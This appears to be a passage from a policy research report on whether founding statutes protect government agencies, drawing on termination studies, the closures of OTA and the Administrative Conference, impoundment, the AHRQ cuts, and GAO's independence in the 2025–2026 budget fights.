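Lewis found that an agency's hazard of termination was about 67 percent higher under a president from a different party than the president in office when the agency began. The hazard more than tripled when one party had controlled the House and the presidency at the agency's creation and the other party later controlled both. In the same model, a founding statute roughly halved the hazard. If the two effects multiply, as the model assumes, a statutory agency facing that full reversal of party control is at greater risk than an executive-created agency whose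 founding party is still in power.

Friendly governments also end agencies. A Democratic president and Congress abolished 83 percent of the New Deal organizations that ended, and many of those were temporary responses to the Depression. Boin and colleagues also found that some protective features worked only later in an organization's life. Independence from any larger agency raised the risk of termination for roughly the first five and a half years and lowered it afterwards.

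### British agencies

A British government with a majority in the House of Commons can usually pass a repeal, so a founding statute should protect an agency less in Britain than in the United States. The best British studies don't test this directly.

Greasley and Hanretty (2016), in *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, followed 723 public bodies that worked at arm's length from ministers between 1985 and 2008. They found no effect from a change of governing party, though they had expected it to put these bodies at risk. Right-wing governments and heavily indebted governments ended more of them. Regulators lasted longer than other bodies. Greasley and Hanretty attribute this to reputation, because a government that abolishes a regulator may frighten investors who relied on stable rules.

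Greasley and Hanretty found that legal form mattered. Non-ministerial departments, which have no minister at their head, outlived most other types, as did executive non-departmental public bodies, which carry out public functions at a distance from ministers. Legislation establishes non-ministerial departments, so the result is consistent with a statute helping them survive. But both types also tend to have more staff and money than the advisory bodies in the sample, and Greasley and Hanretty lacked reliable figures to separate the effect of size from that of legal form.

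A second British study, *The Politics of Agency Death* by James, Petrovsky and colleagues, examined executive agencies from 1989 to 2012. Ministers generally set up these units inside their own departments without legislation. The study found that ministers tended to terminate agencies created by earlier ministers. According to Kuipers and colleagues, 109 of the 153 agencies ended, although the study used an unusually broad definition of ending.

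*The Politics of Agency Death* found that agencies' performance against their targets did not explain which ones were terminated, and that the replacements performed no better than the agencies they replaced. Agencies that depended less on money voted by Parliament were somewhat less likely to be terminated. The study shows how freely ministers reorganize bodies that they can end on their own authority, but it can't show how much protection a statute would have added, because nearly all the agencies in it had the same kind of origin.

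### The US cuts of 2025

Lewis's data end in 1997 and the New Deal data in 2007, so neither covers the Trump administration's mass layoffs of 2025. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), an initiative that President Trump set up that January, coordinated many of them. Political scientist Adam Bonica quickly compiled a list of 123 federal agencies and recorded which had layoffs. He found that agencies with a liberal reputation were more likely to have them, even after he accounted for budget and staff size.

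Bonica's measure of reputation came from a 2014 survey of more than 1,500 federal executives. By 2025 it was out of date, and knowing which agencies DOGE had attacked would have influenced respondents' answers to a new survey. Wu (2025), in *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys*, instead used three AI language models released before the layoffs began. Wu gave each model all 7,503 possible pairs of agencies and asked which agency in each pair people perceived as more liberal. A statistical method then converted the answers into a score for each agency.

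The scores matched the 2014 survey closely, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.90. All three sets predicted the layoffs, while budget and staff size again did not. Wu ran a similar comparison on whether people perceive an agency as a "knowledge institution", one that produces, distributes or legitimizes knowledge. Agencies seen this way were also more likely to have layoffs, even when their ideological scores were the same. This result is more worrying for a government expert body, because its main purpose is to produce knowledge.

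Wu makes no claim about causes. The language models may also have learned from 2024 campaign statements about which agencies a new administration would cut, so the scores may partly reflect the administration's plans. Neither Bonica's analysis nor Wu's includes the legal instrument that founded each agency, so they show which agencies the administration targeted but not whether a statute reduced the damage.

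The outcome they measure is also crude. Wu's data, which run to May 12, 2025, record only whether an agency had any forced layoffs. An agency that dismissed a few people counts the same as one that dismissed nearly everyone, and employees who accepted a buyout don't count. Counting only forced layoffs leaves out most departures. Baehler, a public policy scholar at American University, reports that 322,000 people left the federal government in 2025, only 24,000 of them involuntarily. After new hiring, the net loss was 219,000 people, or about 10 percent of the civilian workforce.

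In March 2025 President Trump ordered seven government bodies to eliminate their nonstatutory components and functions as far as the law allowed, and to cut their statutory functions and staff to the legal minimum, according to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026). A founding statute gave some protection under this order, because officials had to keep whatever it required. But where a statute required an office without specifying its size, the legal minimum could be very small.

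### Whether the statute causes the difference

An agency with many supporters in Congress is more likely to get a founding statute, and those supporters would probably defend the agency even without one. This could explain the whole difference in lifetimes between agencies with founding statutes and those without.

Suppose a statute has no effect on an agency's hazard, and that 100 popular agencies have a hazard of 2 percent a year and 100 unpopular ones have a hazard of 5 percent. Congress has written statutes for 80 of the popular agencies and 20 of the unpopular ones. The average hazard is then 2.6 percent for statutory agencies and 4.4 percent for the others, a ratio of 0.59. In this example, the difference in popularity alone produces a ratio close to the one Lewis found.

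Lewis tried to rule this out. In his 2004 model, he controlled for whether an agency regulates or judges disputes, whether it has its own line in the budget, and whether different parties controlled Congress and the presidency when it began. With these and other controls, the hazard ratio moved only from 0.48 to 0.54. This is somewhat reassuring, but he had no measure of the most important control, the strength of an agency's support among the people it serves. Lewis acknowledges that this would be the ideal measure.

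The bias could also run the other way, so that a simple comparison understates how much statutes help agencies survive. Congress has most reason to write a protective statute when it expects presidents to be hostile to the agency's work. Agencies created by statute may therefore face stronger opposition than those created by the executive. It is hard to say which bias is larger.

The estimates might also be too low because presidents could still use reorganization plans against statutory agencies for much of the period that Lewis studied. Lewis's published tables don't include a separate estimate for the later years, when a statute should have offered more protection.

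Even if the effect is real, it may not come only from making abolition harder. Lewis argues that agencies with more independence from the president produce policies closer to what Congress wants, so Congress has less reason to end them. Fixed terms and party-balance rules are associated with longer agency lives even though they do little to make abolition harder, which supports his argument. But he assumed the link between independence and policy and could not measure it.

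The samples also cover small expert bodies poorly. Lewis left out advisory commissions, many research institutions, and offices too small to be listed in the Government Manual. The National Institute of Mental Health and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory are among the exclusions. A testing unit inside a larger agency would seldom appear. Such units are probably easier to close than the executive-created agencies Lewis studied, and fewer people would notice, so the gap between them and statutory bodies may be wider than the published one. This is a guess, because nobody has counted them.

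The data also don't show what happened to an agency's staff. Congress ended both the Bureau of Mines and the National Biological Service in the mid-1990s, and each counts as one termination. More than 1,200 people at the Bureau of Mines lost their jobs, according to Boin and colleagues, while most employees of the National Biological Service moved to another agency. The four older narcotics agencies that ended when the government created the Drug Enforcement Administration also count as terminations, although they ended because their work was expanding.

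The coding doesn't track legal existence perfectly either. Lewis recorded the Office of Technology Assessment as terminated in 1995, when it closed, although its founding act is still in force. The data also don't count an agency as terminated if it stays open on paper but loses most of its people or money. Carpenter and Lewis chose to leave out such cases, partly because they thought these were rare and often led to formal abolition anyway. That choice was reasonable in 2004 but is harder to defend after 2025, when, as Brookings' *How will we know if DOGE is succeeding* points out, the administration emptied the US Agency for International Development (USAID) without asking Congress to repeal the law behind it.

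These studies also classify agencies by how they began. None follows executive-created bodies that later received a statute and compares them with similar bodies that did not. That comparison would come closest to measuring the value of codification, but it would still have to account for Congress choosing which bodies to codify.

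## How a body ends when its money stops but its law remains

Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 by ending its funding, without repealing its founding act. It could do this because a founding act is an ordinary law, and one Congress cannot oblige a later Congress to pay for anything. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a small agency that studies how other agencies make rules and decide cases, lost its funding the same year. Its statute also stayed in force, and Congress paid to reopen it about fifteen years later.

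### Why defunding is easier than repeal

Opponents of a body have to pass a law to repeal its founding statute, but they can defund it by blocking one, because most bodies need a new appropriation every year. If the year's spending act leaves a body out, the body has no money to pay its staff once the old appropriation runs out.

The body's money is also a small part of a bill that funds many other things. Suppose most members of Congress mildly favor an expert body, but the chair of the subcommittee that drafts its spending bill wants to close it and leaves out its money. Supporters then have to restore the money by amendment and keep it in the final version, which negotiators from the two chambers write. If they fail, they can only vote against the whole bill, and few members would hold up the budgets of dozens of agencies to save one small office. A president who likes the body has the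 same problem, because a veto would reject the whole bill.

The Senate's 60-vote threshold doesn't help much either. It lets 41 senators block a repeal, which keeps the old law in force, but blocking a spending bill doesn't provide any new money.

When Congress misses its budget deadline, it usually passes a stopgap that continues the previous year's funding for a few weeks or months, and a body funded that year normally keeps its money during that time. So to close one body while the rest of the government stays open, its opponents generally need a spending act that omits it.

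### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress passed the office's founding act in 1972 and first funded it for fiscal 1974, at $2 million. By fiscal 1995 its budget was $21.3 million, according to the Congressional Research Service. Annual spending acts capped its permanent staff, at 143 from fiscal 1985 on. Contractors did much of the work, and the fiscal 1994 staff count of 197 apparently included them. A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, set the office's policies.

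After Republicans took control of Congress in January 1995, they eliminated the office's funding as part of a pledge to cut legislative branch staff, according to Graves and Schuman (2019), in *Fact Sheet*. Representative Ron Packard, chair of the House subcommittee responsible for the legislative branch's budget, argued that the office duplicated work that the Congressional Research Service, GAO and the National Academy of Sciences could do. Some Republicans had also distrusted the office since the 1980s, when it published a skeptical study of President Reagan's missile defense plan. Packard, however, told the House that the office had "done a good job" and employed "good, solid professionals".

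The office's main defender was also a Republican, Representative Amo Houghton, who chaired its board. He proposed moving its work and most of its analysts to the Congressional Research Service. Another supporter, Representative Henry Hyde, said this would cut 50 of 190 jobs and reduce the budget from $22 million to $15 million.

Accounts differ on whether the House passed the amendment. The Congressional Research Service's history says it did not pass, but also quotes a 1995 Senate committee report that objects to a transfer the House had "adopted". The Senate committee is more likely to be right about the House vote because it was working from the House's bill. The history's statement may mean only that the transfer never became law.

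The Senate committee rejected the transfer of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to the Congressional Research Service because it thought the merger would harm the Service. Supporters in both chambers offered amendments to fund OTA and kept pressing until the final negotiations, according to a closing document from the office. The final act provided only $3.6 million, to pay for an orderly closure. The office closed on September 29, 1995, two days before the new fiscal year began, according to its publication *The OTA Legacy*.

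If the House did vote for Houghton's plan, the case shows how defunding differs from repeal. A House majority that wanted to keep the office's work going could have defeated a repeal bill on its own, but it needed the Senate's agreement to fund that work. The Senate did not agree, and the office closed.

Several members of Congress have since tried to fund the office again. The Congressional Research Service's *Technology Assessment in Congress* (2006) describes unsuccessful proposals from 2003 and 2004 to restore its funding. The House proposed $6 million for fiscal 2020, but the final act dropped it. That amount would have been less than a fifth of the office's 1995 budget after inflation.

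Reopening the office would have taken more than money. Under the 1972 act, only the board can appoint a director, and Congress has not set up a board since the office closed. House and Senate leaders would have had to name twelve board members before anyone could hire an analyst. Congress had also since begun asking GAO for technology assessments, so a revived office would have faced Packard's charge of duplication again, with better evidence for it.

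### The Administrative Conference

Congress created the Administrative Conference by statute in 1964 but gave it no appropriation until 1968, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Administrative Conference of the United States* (2010). Over the next 28 years, a small staff, with help from outside experts, produced nearly 200 recommendations on how agencies should work.

The conference was one of hundreds of small programs that the new Republican majority eliminated to cut the budget, according to the IBM Center for The Business of Government (2010). Pritzker, the conference's deputy general counsel, writes that it stopped work on October 31, 1995, for lack of funds. It had been spending only about $2 million a year.

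Congress reauthorized the conference in October 2004 but appropriated no money, and the authorization expired, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Report 110-390*. Congress reauthorized it again in 2008. In March 2009, a $410 billion spending act included $1.5 million for the conference, its first money since the mid-1990s, according to Madia's *Government Improvement Panel Finally Funded* (2009). Being a tiny item in a very large bill probably helped, because an opponent would have had to fight the whole bill to remove it. The conference resumed work in 2010 under a new chairman.

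| | Office of Technology Assessment | Administrative Conference |
|---|---|---|
| Founding act | 1972 | 1964 |
| Yearly budget before closing | $21.3 million | About $2 million |
| Stopped work | September 1995 | October 1995 |
| Founding act repealed | No | No |
| First new money | None so far | $1.5 million, 2009 |
| Reopened | No | 2010 |

The surviving statute made it easier to reopen the conference, because supporters did not have to win agreement on a new founding act and could point to a body with a known design and a long record. The advantage was modest. Supporters still went through two reauthorizations, and the conference reopened more than five years after the first. A Congress that badly wanted such an agency could also have created a new one.

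The surviving statute has so far done very little for the technology office. Congress could revive the office without passing a new founding law, but it has never provided the money. Cost and controversy may explain why the conference was revived and the office was not. The conference was cheap and dealt with procedure, while the office cost ten times as much and had made enemies over missile defense. This explanation is a guess, since there are only two cases to compare.

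The statute did not save anyone's job in either case. OpenTheBooks' *Administrative Conference of the United States* lists federal spending on the conference as zero in every year from 1997 to 2009. An employee who lost a job there in 1995 would have had to wait about fifteen years for the conference to reopen, with no right to be rehired.

### How a president can withhold money

Congress defunded both of these bodies. A president who dislikes a body that Congress still funds may try to withhold its money, which is called impoundment. After President Nixon refused to spend billions of dollars that Congress had appropriated, Congress passed the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, which permits impoundment only in limited circumstances and requires the president to notify Congress.

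The act allows two kinds of withholding. A deferral delays spending within the fiscal year. The president may defer money to prepare for contingencies, to save money through greater efficiency, or where another law specifically allows it, but not because he disagrees with the program. A rescission cancels the money for good, and only Congress can enact one. The president may propose a rescission and hold the money for 45 days while Congress considers it. If Congress does not pass a rescission bill by then, he has to release the money.

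Suppose the invented Office of Battery Safety has $12 million that it must commit by September 30. If the president proposes a rescission on March 1 and Congress does not act, the office gets its money back in the spring and has months to use it. If he waits until September 25, the 45-day withholding period runs until at least November 9. The money expires before then, so the office loses it even though Congress never voted to cancel it.

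This late-year version is called a pocket rescission. It works only on money about to expire, so a multi-year appropriation gives a body some protection. GAO considers the tactic illegal. In its view, a president cannot use the 45-day hold to keep money past its expiry date, and officials must release it in time for the agency to use it.

In 2025, President Trump canceled $4.9 billion in foreign aid through a pocket rescission, the first in nearly 50 years, according to *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending* (Freking, 2026). The Supreme Court declined to block it and gave weight to the president's authority over foreign affairs. Ruling at an early stage of the case, the Court held that the plaintiffs probably could not sue to force the spending and did not decide whether the tactic was legal, according to *Trump Unilaterally Cancels Congressionally Approved Spending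 on Immigration Services* (Executive Watch, 2026).

In 2026, Trump again tried to let funding expire by proposing to cancel it late in the fiscal year, this time for domestic programs. On September 25, five days before the fiscal year ended, he proposed canceling more than $800 million from 11 accounts. The House was out of session until after the November election, so Congress had almost no chance to respond. The package covered health, education and other programs, according to Roll Call's *Trump’s funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says* (2026). Four days after the proposal, GAO repeated that the money could not lawfully expire this way. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, expected the courts to make the final decision, and Democrats began working on stricter language for the next spending bills.

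The foreign-affairs reasoning would be hard to apply to a domestic testing or research body. The ruling on who can sue is more worrying for such a body, because a right to the money is of little use if nobody can enforce it in time.

### The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality

Officials can also withhold money by leaving it unspent, without telling Congress. The clearest recent example among science bodies is the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, part of the Department of Health and Human Services. Congress established it in 1999, and it pays for research on how to make medical care safer and better. One study it supported found that checklists and hand hygiene could prevent bloodstream infections from catheters, and the agency helped hospitals across the country adopt these practices.

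In April 2025 the department announced mass layoffs at the agency, including all the employees who processed grants. The agency then stopped the grant application reviews that its statute requires. In late July it told some applicants that it could not issue any funding because it had no grant staff left, according to the Society of General Internal Medicine's *Complaint* (2025), which began a lawsuit over the unspent money.

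The lawsuit had some effect. According to Public Citizen, whose lawyers represent the plaintiffs, the agency approved 35 awards worth more than $20 million from September 10 on, and the court extended the agency's deadline for spending its 2025 money from September 30 to the end of December. Hellmann reports in *'Nobody answers'* that $80 million still went back to the Treasury. That was about a fifth of the agency's budget for the year.

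Congress rejected the president's 2026 budget proposal to move the agency's functions into a new Office of Strategy, and appropriated $345 million for the agency, 6.4 percent less than the year before. By the spring of 2026 the agency had spent none of this money, and about 90 of its 300 employees remained. By late July it had spent less than $15 million on grants, according to *Trump Has Quietly Throttled an Agency* (Allen, 2026).

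Researchers with existing awards lost money too. The agency did not renew 150 research and training awards, which had about $94 million left to pay out, according to AcademyHealth's *Non-Continuation of AHRQ Research and Training Awards*. Most recipients learned the reason from a form letter in July 2026, typically almost a year after their funding stopped. AcademyHealth represents researchers who depend on these grants, so it has an interest in the dispute, but it drew its figures from federal grant records.

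The department disputes that it was depriving the agency of money. A spokesman blamed the slow start in 2026 on a government shutdown and the late passage of the spending act. He also said the agency was shifting its work toward the administration's priorities and would award new grants later. In court, the government argued that the statute does not require the agency to issue any grants, and that the money was a lump sum the agency could use for any part of its mission.

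GAO accepted part of this argument about the 2025 money in *Department of Health and Human Services*, a legal decision of October 7, 2026. It agreed that a lump sum leaves an agency wide discretion over which programs to fund. Directions in a committee report do not bind the agency unless Congress writes them into the appropriation. But GAO found that this discretion does not allow an agency to leave the money unspent. It also rejected the claim that this was only a programmatic delay, the kind that arises in the normal course of running a program. The department broke the Impoundment Control Act by withholding the money without sending Congress the required message, after laying off the people who awarded it.

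The decision came eighteen months after the layoffs. GAO cannot order a department to spend money, and even full compliance might not have revived the research, because the department could lawfully have spent the lump sum on other work within the agency's mission. By September 2026, senators were asking about agreements that had moved the agency's money to other agencies and purposes, according to AcademyHealth's *AHRQ Funding Questions, Preventive Care, and the Evidence Needed* (2026).

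The agency lost most of its staff and most of its grantmaking, even though its founding statute and yearly appropriation survived. According to AcademyHealth's *Senate Appropriations Bill Supports AHRQ and USPSTF* (2026), the department has asked Congress to cut the agency's funding by a third for 2027, while the Senate Appropriations Committee has proposed a bill that supports the agency.

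## Why GAO and the Congressional Research Service have lasted

GAO has audited federal spending since 1921. The Congressional Research Service, which answers questions and writes analyses for members of Congress and committees, began in 1914. Both have a statute, and unlike the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), both are still open. Supporters of founding statutes can cite them as evidence, but the Research Service had no permanent statute for its first 32 years, and GAO has about three quarters fewer employees than in 1946.

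### The Comptroller General

Congress created GAO in the Budget and Accounting Act of June 10, 1921, according to the encyclopedia article *Comptroller General of the United States*. The president nominates its head, the Comptroller General, subject to Senate confirmation, but has little hold over the job after that. The U.S. Code's *Title 31* sets a term of 15 years, longer than any president can serve. It also forbids a second term, so nobody can use the promise of reappointment to influence GAO's findings.

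Congress can remove a Comptroller General by impeachment or, after a hearing, by joint resolution. It can use a joint resolution only for permanent disability, inefficiency, neglect of duty, malfeasance, a felony, or seriously immoral conduct. The statute gives the president no power to dismiss a Comptroller General, though he can veto a joint resolution to remove one.

The law also prevents the president from installing an outsider as temporary head of GAO when the Comptroller General's job falls vacant. The deputy head takes over, and if GAO has no deputy either, the job goes to a GAO employee whom the Comptroller General had designated.

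These removal rules led to the most important court case about GAO, *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986). A 1985 law meant to eliminate the federal deficit required the Comptroller General to work out automatic spending cuts and the president to make them. The Supreme Court struck this arrangement down. It held that Congress cannot execute the laws itself, so it cannot give that work to an official it can remove. Defenders of the law argued that the Comptroller General was independent in practice. The Court disagreed because, according to Justia's case summary, grounds for removal such as "inefficiency" could cover "any number of actual or perceived transgressions of the legislative will".

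Under the ruling, GAO can investigate, report and give legal opinions, but Congress can't assign it to carry out a law. The ruling also helps protect GAO, because the Court treated it as part of the legislative branch, which presidents don't direct.

GAO's employees also have some legal independence from the president. Since 1980 GAO has run its own personnel system, separate from the one the president's Office of Personnel Management oversees for most of the executive branch. Employees can challenge a dismissal before GAO's own appeals board. According to the statute as published on govinfo, only the other board members can remove a member, and only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. These rules do not protect employees if Congress cuts the money for their salaries.

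### The Research Service and the Librarian of Congress

The Congressional Research Service began without a permanent law. In 1914 Congress funded a reference unit at the Library of Congress through a yearly spending act, and it renewed the funding each year. The Legislative Reorganization Act of 1946 gave the unit a permanent legal basis. A second reorganization act, in 1970, gave it its present name and a larger role.

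For decades, then, the Research Service had money but no founding statute, the opposite of OTA's position since 1995. This early history is weak evidence about what happens when an agency is under attack, since few people probably had a reason to want a small reference unit closed.

The unit grew rapidly after the 1970 act. It had 160 employees in 1947, 332 in 1970 and 741 by 1975, according to Brookings' *Staffs of Congressional Support Agencies, FY1946* (2017). The statute may have helped, but Congress was also expanding its expertise in other ways during those years. In 1974, two years after establishing OTA, it created the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates what bills would cost.

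The law protects the head of the Congressional Research Service much less than the head of GAO. *Legislative Branch Agency Appointments* (Brudnick, 2024) describes how each agency that works for Congress gets its leader.

| Body | Who chooses the head | Term | Limits on removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | The president, with the Senate's consent | 15 years, once | Only Congress, by impeachment or for listed causes |
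| Library of Congress | The president, with the Senate's consent | 10 years, renewable | None in the statute |
| Congressional Research Service | The Librarian of Congress, after consulting a committee of Congress | None set | None in the statute |
| CBO | The Speaker of the House and the Senate's president pro tempore | 4 years, renewable | Either chamber can remove the director |

A president can therefore influence the Research Service indirectly, by choosing a Librarian of Congress, who can choose a new director. He has no comparable influence over CBO, because Congress appoints its director without him.

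### A century of staff cuts

GAO's legal existence has been secure for a century, but its workforce has not. The figures below come from Brookings and count full-time employees.

| Year | GAO | Research Service | CBO | OTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 10,695 | 160 | | |
| 1970 | 4,704 | 332 | | |
| 1980 | 5,196 | 868 | 218 | 122 |
| 1994 | 4,572 | 835 | 218 | 143 |
| 1996 | 3,677 | 729 | 232 | Closed |
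| 1998 | 3,245 | 708 | 219 | |
| 2015 | 2,989 | 609 | 235 | |

Much of the decline after the Second World War reflects a change in GAO's work. It had employed thousands of clerks to check individual payments, but later left most of that checking to the agencies that made the payments.

The decline of the 1990s is harder to explain that way. GAO's staff fell 36 percent, from 5,062 in 1992 to 3,245 in 1998. The decline began while Democrats still controlled Congress, but the steepest part came with the fiscal 1996 budget, which also closed OTA. Congress kept GAO, but between 1994 and 1996 the agency lost 895 jobs, about six times as many as OTA's entire permanent staff. Some of those people will have retired or left by choice, so this isn't a count of dismissals.

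GAO continued its main work with a smaller staff. Brookings' *Vital Stats Congress has a staffing problem too* finds that GAO lost nearly 2,000 employees between 1975 and 2015 while its responsibilities stayed roughly the same. The Research Service shrank more slowly. It lost about 13 percent of its staff between 1994 and 1996 and never returned to its 1980 size.

### The budget fights of 2025 and 2026

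GAO's budget came under attack again after Trump returned to office, partly because GAO kept finding that his administration had unlawfully withheld money. GAO asked for $933 million for fiscal 2026, a 15 percent increase, mainly to rebuild its staff, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Wants 15% Budget Jump for Staff, Adds Fraud, Cyber Work*. House appropriators instead proposed cutting its budget by about half. The final act, which became law in November 2025, gave GAO $811.9 million, the same as the year before, as Williams Brown (2026) told a Senate subcommittee in *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*.

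The next year, the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 28, along party lines, for a smaller cut. Its bill would give GAO $611.9 million for fiscal 2027, a 25 percent reduction, according to Roll Call. Senate Republicans responded in November with a draft that provided $860 million, the amount GAO had requested (Heller 2026, *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts*).

| Fiscal year | GAO's request | House proposal | Outcome |
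|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $933 million | A cut of about half | $811.9 million |
| 2027 | $860 million | $611.9 million | $861 million in a bill released December 8, 2026 |

The 2027 figure comes from Nehls (2026), *Appropriators Offer Much Stronger Leg Branch Bill in CR*, written when both chambers still had to pass the bill. Nehls credits the Senate, which would not accept the House's cuts in either year. GAO's founding statute guarantees no money, so it did not decide the outcome. GAO was helped by the requirement that both chambers agree on a spending bill, because its supporters held the Senate and could refuse a cut. The same requirement had hurt OTA in 1995.

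GAO's appropriation was the same in 2025 and 2026, but its workforce fell from the equivalent of 3,556 full-time employees to 3,353 because pay and health insurance cost more each year. Even with the increase it requested for 2027, GAO could pay for only 3,210, about 10 percent fewer than it had at the end of fiscal 2024.

The House committee also tried to weaken GAO's powers. Its bill would have barred the Comptroller General from suing over withheld money unless Congress specifically authorized the lawsuit. It would also have limited GAO's ability to sue for agency records, according to *Weakening GAO Harms Taxpayers and Decreases Accountability*, a letter from POGO, which campaigns against government waste and opposed the cuts. An auditor that can't get records can do little auditing, even if it still exists in law. The Senate draft left out the restriction on suing over withheld money.

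### DOGE and the dismissal of the Librarian

Trump's administration also tested GAO's independence directly. On May 13, 2025, DOGE, the president's cost-cutting initiative, emailed GAO to discuss assigning a team to it, citing the executive order that had created DOGE. Three days later GAO's general counsel, Emmanuelli Perez, refused. In *Message regarding Government Accountability Office and Department of Government Efficiency* (2025), she cited *Bowsher* and wrote that GAO belongs to the legislative branch and "is not subject to Executive Orders".

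GAO's staff kept the team out, according to Democracy Docket's *Congressional Agency Rebuffs Trump Bid to Expand Power Grab*. NIST also has a founding statute, but it could not have refused in the same way because it is an executive-branch agency.

Being in the legislative branch did not protect the Librarian of Congress, Carla Hayden. Trump dismissed her the same month, more than a year before her ten-year term was due to end, and named Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche in her place. The Library's staff did not accept Blanche as its head. Robert Newlen, a longtime official who had been interim director of the Research Service, ran the Library as acting Librarian instead.

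The dismissal left the Research Service open and its statute unchanged, but it showed how a president could take control of the Service. A Librarian loyal to the White House could have replaced the director with someone who steered analysts away from awkward subjects. The Service also answers confidential questions from members of both parties. Opposition members might stop asking them if they thought the administration could find out, and the Service would then lose much of its work while keeping its budget and staff.

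Trump's treatment of another expert office in the Library suggests that this risk is real. He moved to fire Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, shortly after her office published a draft report warning about the effects of using copyrighted material to train AI models, according to Roll Call's *House votes to take over librarian of Congress appointment power* (2026). The timing doesn't prove that the report was the reason, and Perlmutter has challenged the firing in court. The Copyright Office is a more natural target for a president than the Research Service, because it administers copyright law as well as advising Congress.

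Congress responded by trying to take the appointment away from the president. In June 2026 the House passed a bill by voice vote that would let congressional leaders choose the Librarian. In exchange, the president would appoint the head of the Copyright Office. According to Nehls, the spending package of December 8 includes the change to the Librarian's appointment. If that change becomes law, the Research Service will answer to a Librarian chosen by Congress.

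Congress had made the same change once before, in December 2023, when it gave a commission of its own members the power to appoint the Architect of the Capitol, who maintains the Capitol buildings. The Biden White House had dismissed the Architect that February after an inspector general found that he had misused his position. Few people objected, but the dismissal had already shown that a president could fire the head of a legislative agency whose statute did not forbid it.

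### Choosing a new head of GAO

The December package would not change how the Comptroller General is appointed, which was the more urgent question in late 2026. Gene Dodaro finished his 15-year term at the end of 2025. Orice Williams Brown, a GAO official, became acting head, so the vacancy rules worked as Congress had intended.

They did not settle who would come next. Under a 1980 law, a commission of congressional leaders from both parties must recommend at least three people to the president. *Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down* (Krawzak, 2026) describes how earlier searches went. In 1981 the commission sent President Reagan eight names, and he chose one. In the 1990s its members interviewed candidates for months but could not agree, so each party sent President Clinton its own list. He picked David Walker, who was on both. After Walker resigned in 2008, the commission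 interviewed about 20 people over two years before Dodaro, already the acting head, got the job.

In November 2026, Republican leaders skipped this process. Democrats had just won control of Congress and would take over in January. Staff for Senator Rand Paul, who chaired the committee responsible for the nomination, asked some Democratic offices on a Wednesday afternoon for suggestions by eight the next morning. Paul replied to critics that Democrats had known about the vacancy "for months and months and months".

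Trump then nominated Eric Ueland, a senior official in the White House budget office. That office had been GAO's main opponent in the disputes over withheld money, and its director had called GAO "hyper partisan". Krawzak (2026), in *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO*, calls the choice of a top budget official for this post unprecedented. Senator Patty Murray accused Ueland of organizing the administration's mass firings. Two Republican senators also had doubts. Heckman (2026), in *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee as Senate tees up year-end confirmation*, reports that the committee had approved Ueland by December 1, but that one of the two, Thom Tillis, had kept him out of a group vote on many nominees.

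The statute does not require the president to choose from the commission's list, and it sets no penalty for skipping the commission. The protection depended on leaders of both parties wanting to use the commission.

If the Senate confirms Ueland, the rules that kept GAO independent would protect him until his term ends in about 2041. A later Congress that thought he was ignoring unlawful withholding of funds could remove him only by impeaching him or by passing a joint resolution, which the president could veto. Long terms and limits on removal protect whoever holds the job, so how much they help an agency depends on who is appointed.

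### Statute, location and usefulness

In 1995, GAO, the Congressional Research Service, OTA and CBO all had founding statutes and were all part of the legislative branch, so neither fact can explain why Congress closed OTA and kept the others. In the budget that closed OTA, GAO and the Research Service lost staff, while CBO grew from 214 employees to 232.

CBO, another small office dating from the early 1970s, is the best comparison for OTA. Congress uses CBO's estimates whenever it considers what a bill would cost, and it had no easy replacement for them. But Congress could pass almost any bill without an OTA study. Those studies often took more than a year, and only committee chairs, OTA's board or its director could request one. This supports the view that Congress keeps the bodies it uses every day. It also counts against age as the main explanation, because CBO was two years younger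 than OTA. However, one pair of agencies cannot settle the question, and OTA's work on missile defense had made enemies for reasons unrelated to how often members used it.

GAO's work is similarly tied to the routine of Congress. According to Williams Brown, it regularly works for the leaders of more than 90 percent of standing committees. In fiscal 2025 its experts testified at 46 hearings and gave members and their staff technical help more than 640 times. She gave these figures while asking for money, so she had reason to choose flattering ones, but the committees can easily check them against their own experience.

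GAO's usefulness and its legal protection overlap, because about half of its ongoing work consists of studies that Congress has formally required. Each requirement gives some committee a reason to want GAO open, so GAO may owe more of its security to these later mandates than to the 1921 act that founded it. OTA also had a founding statute, but far fewer people were waiting for work it was required to deliver.

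Being useful did not protect GAO's size. Congress relied on it in the 1990s and still cut its staff by a third. GAO is also more useful to some members than to others. Its findings on withheld money help members who want to restrain the president but annoy those who support him, and in 2025 and 2026 his supporters ran the House committee that proposed cutting GAO's budget. The budget did not fall, because the Senate resisted the cuts rather than because members generally agreed that GAO was valuable.

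The statute and a place in the legislative branch mattered more against a president than against Congress. GAO could turn DOGE away because GAO was in the legislative branch. The Library of Congress was in the same branch, but the statute did not protect its head from dismissal, and Trump fired her. This contrast suggests that being in the legislative branch works best with limits on removal. The comparison does not fully test this, because Trump never tried to fire GAO's head, Dodaro. By May 2025 he had only about seven months left in his term, so a president who wanted him gone could wait.

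An executive-branch body such as the AI Safety Institute could make itself useful to Congress, but it could not refuse an executive order on the same grounds as GAO. Congress could instead set up a testing body in its own branch, as it did with OTA. Under *Bowsher*, that body could study AI models and publish its findings, but Congress could not let it enforce rules on the companies that make the models.

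## How staff are cut while the law stays in force

GAO kept its statute in the 1990s but lost a third of its staff because Congress cut its budget. In the executive branch, a department head can make deeper cuts without a vote in Congress. A founding statute seldom prevents this, because it seldom specifies how many people the body must employ.

Congress has left staff numbers to department heads since 1789, when it created the first departments. One act of that year required the heads of Treasury, State and War to appoint "such clerks therein respectively as they shall find necessary". Constitutional Accountability Center (2026), a progressive legal group, cites the act as evidence that Congress wanted the departments to have the staff they needed. That is probably right, but the same wording also lets a department head decide that few clerks are necessary.

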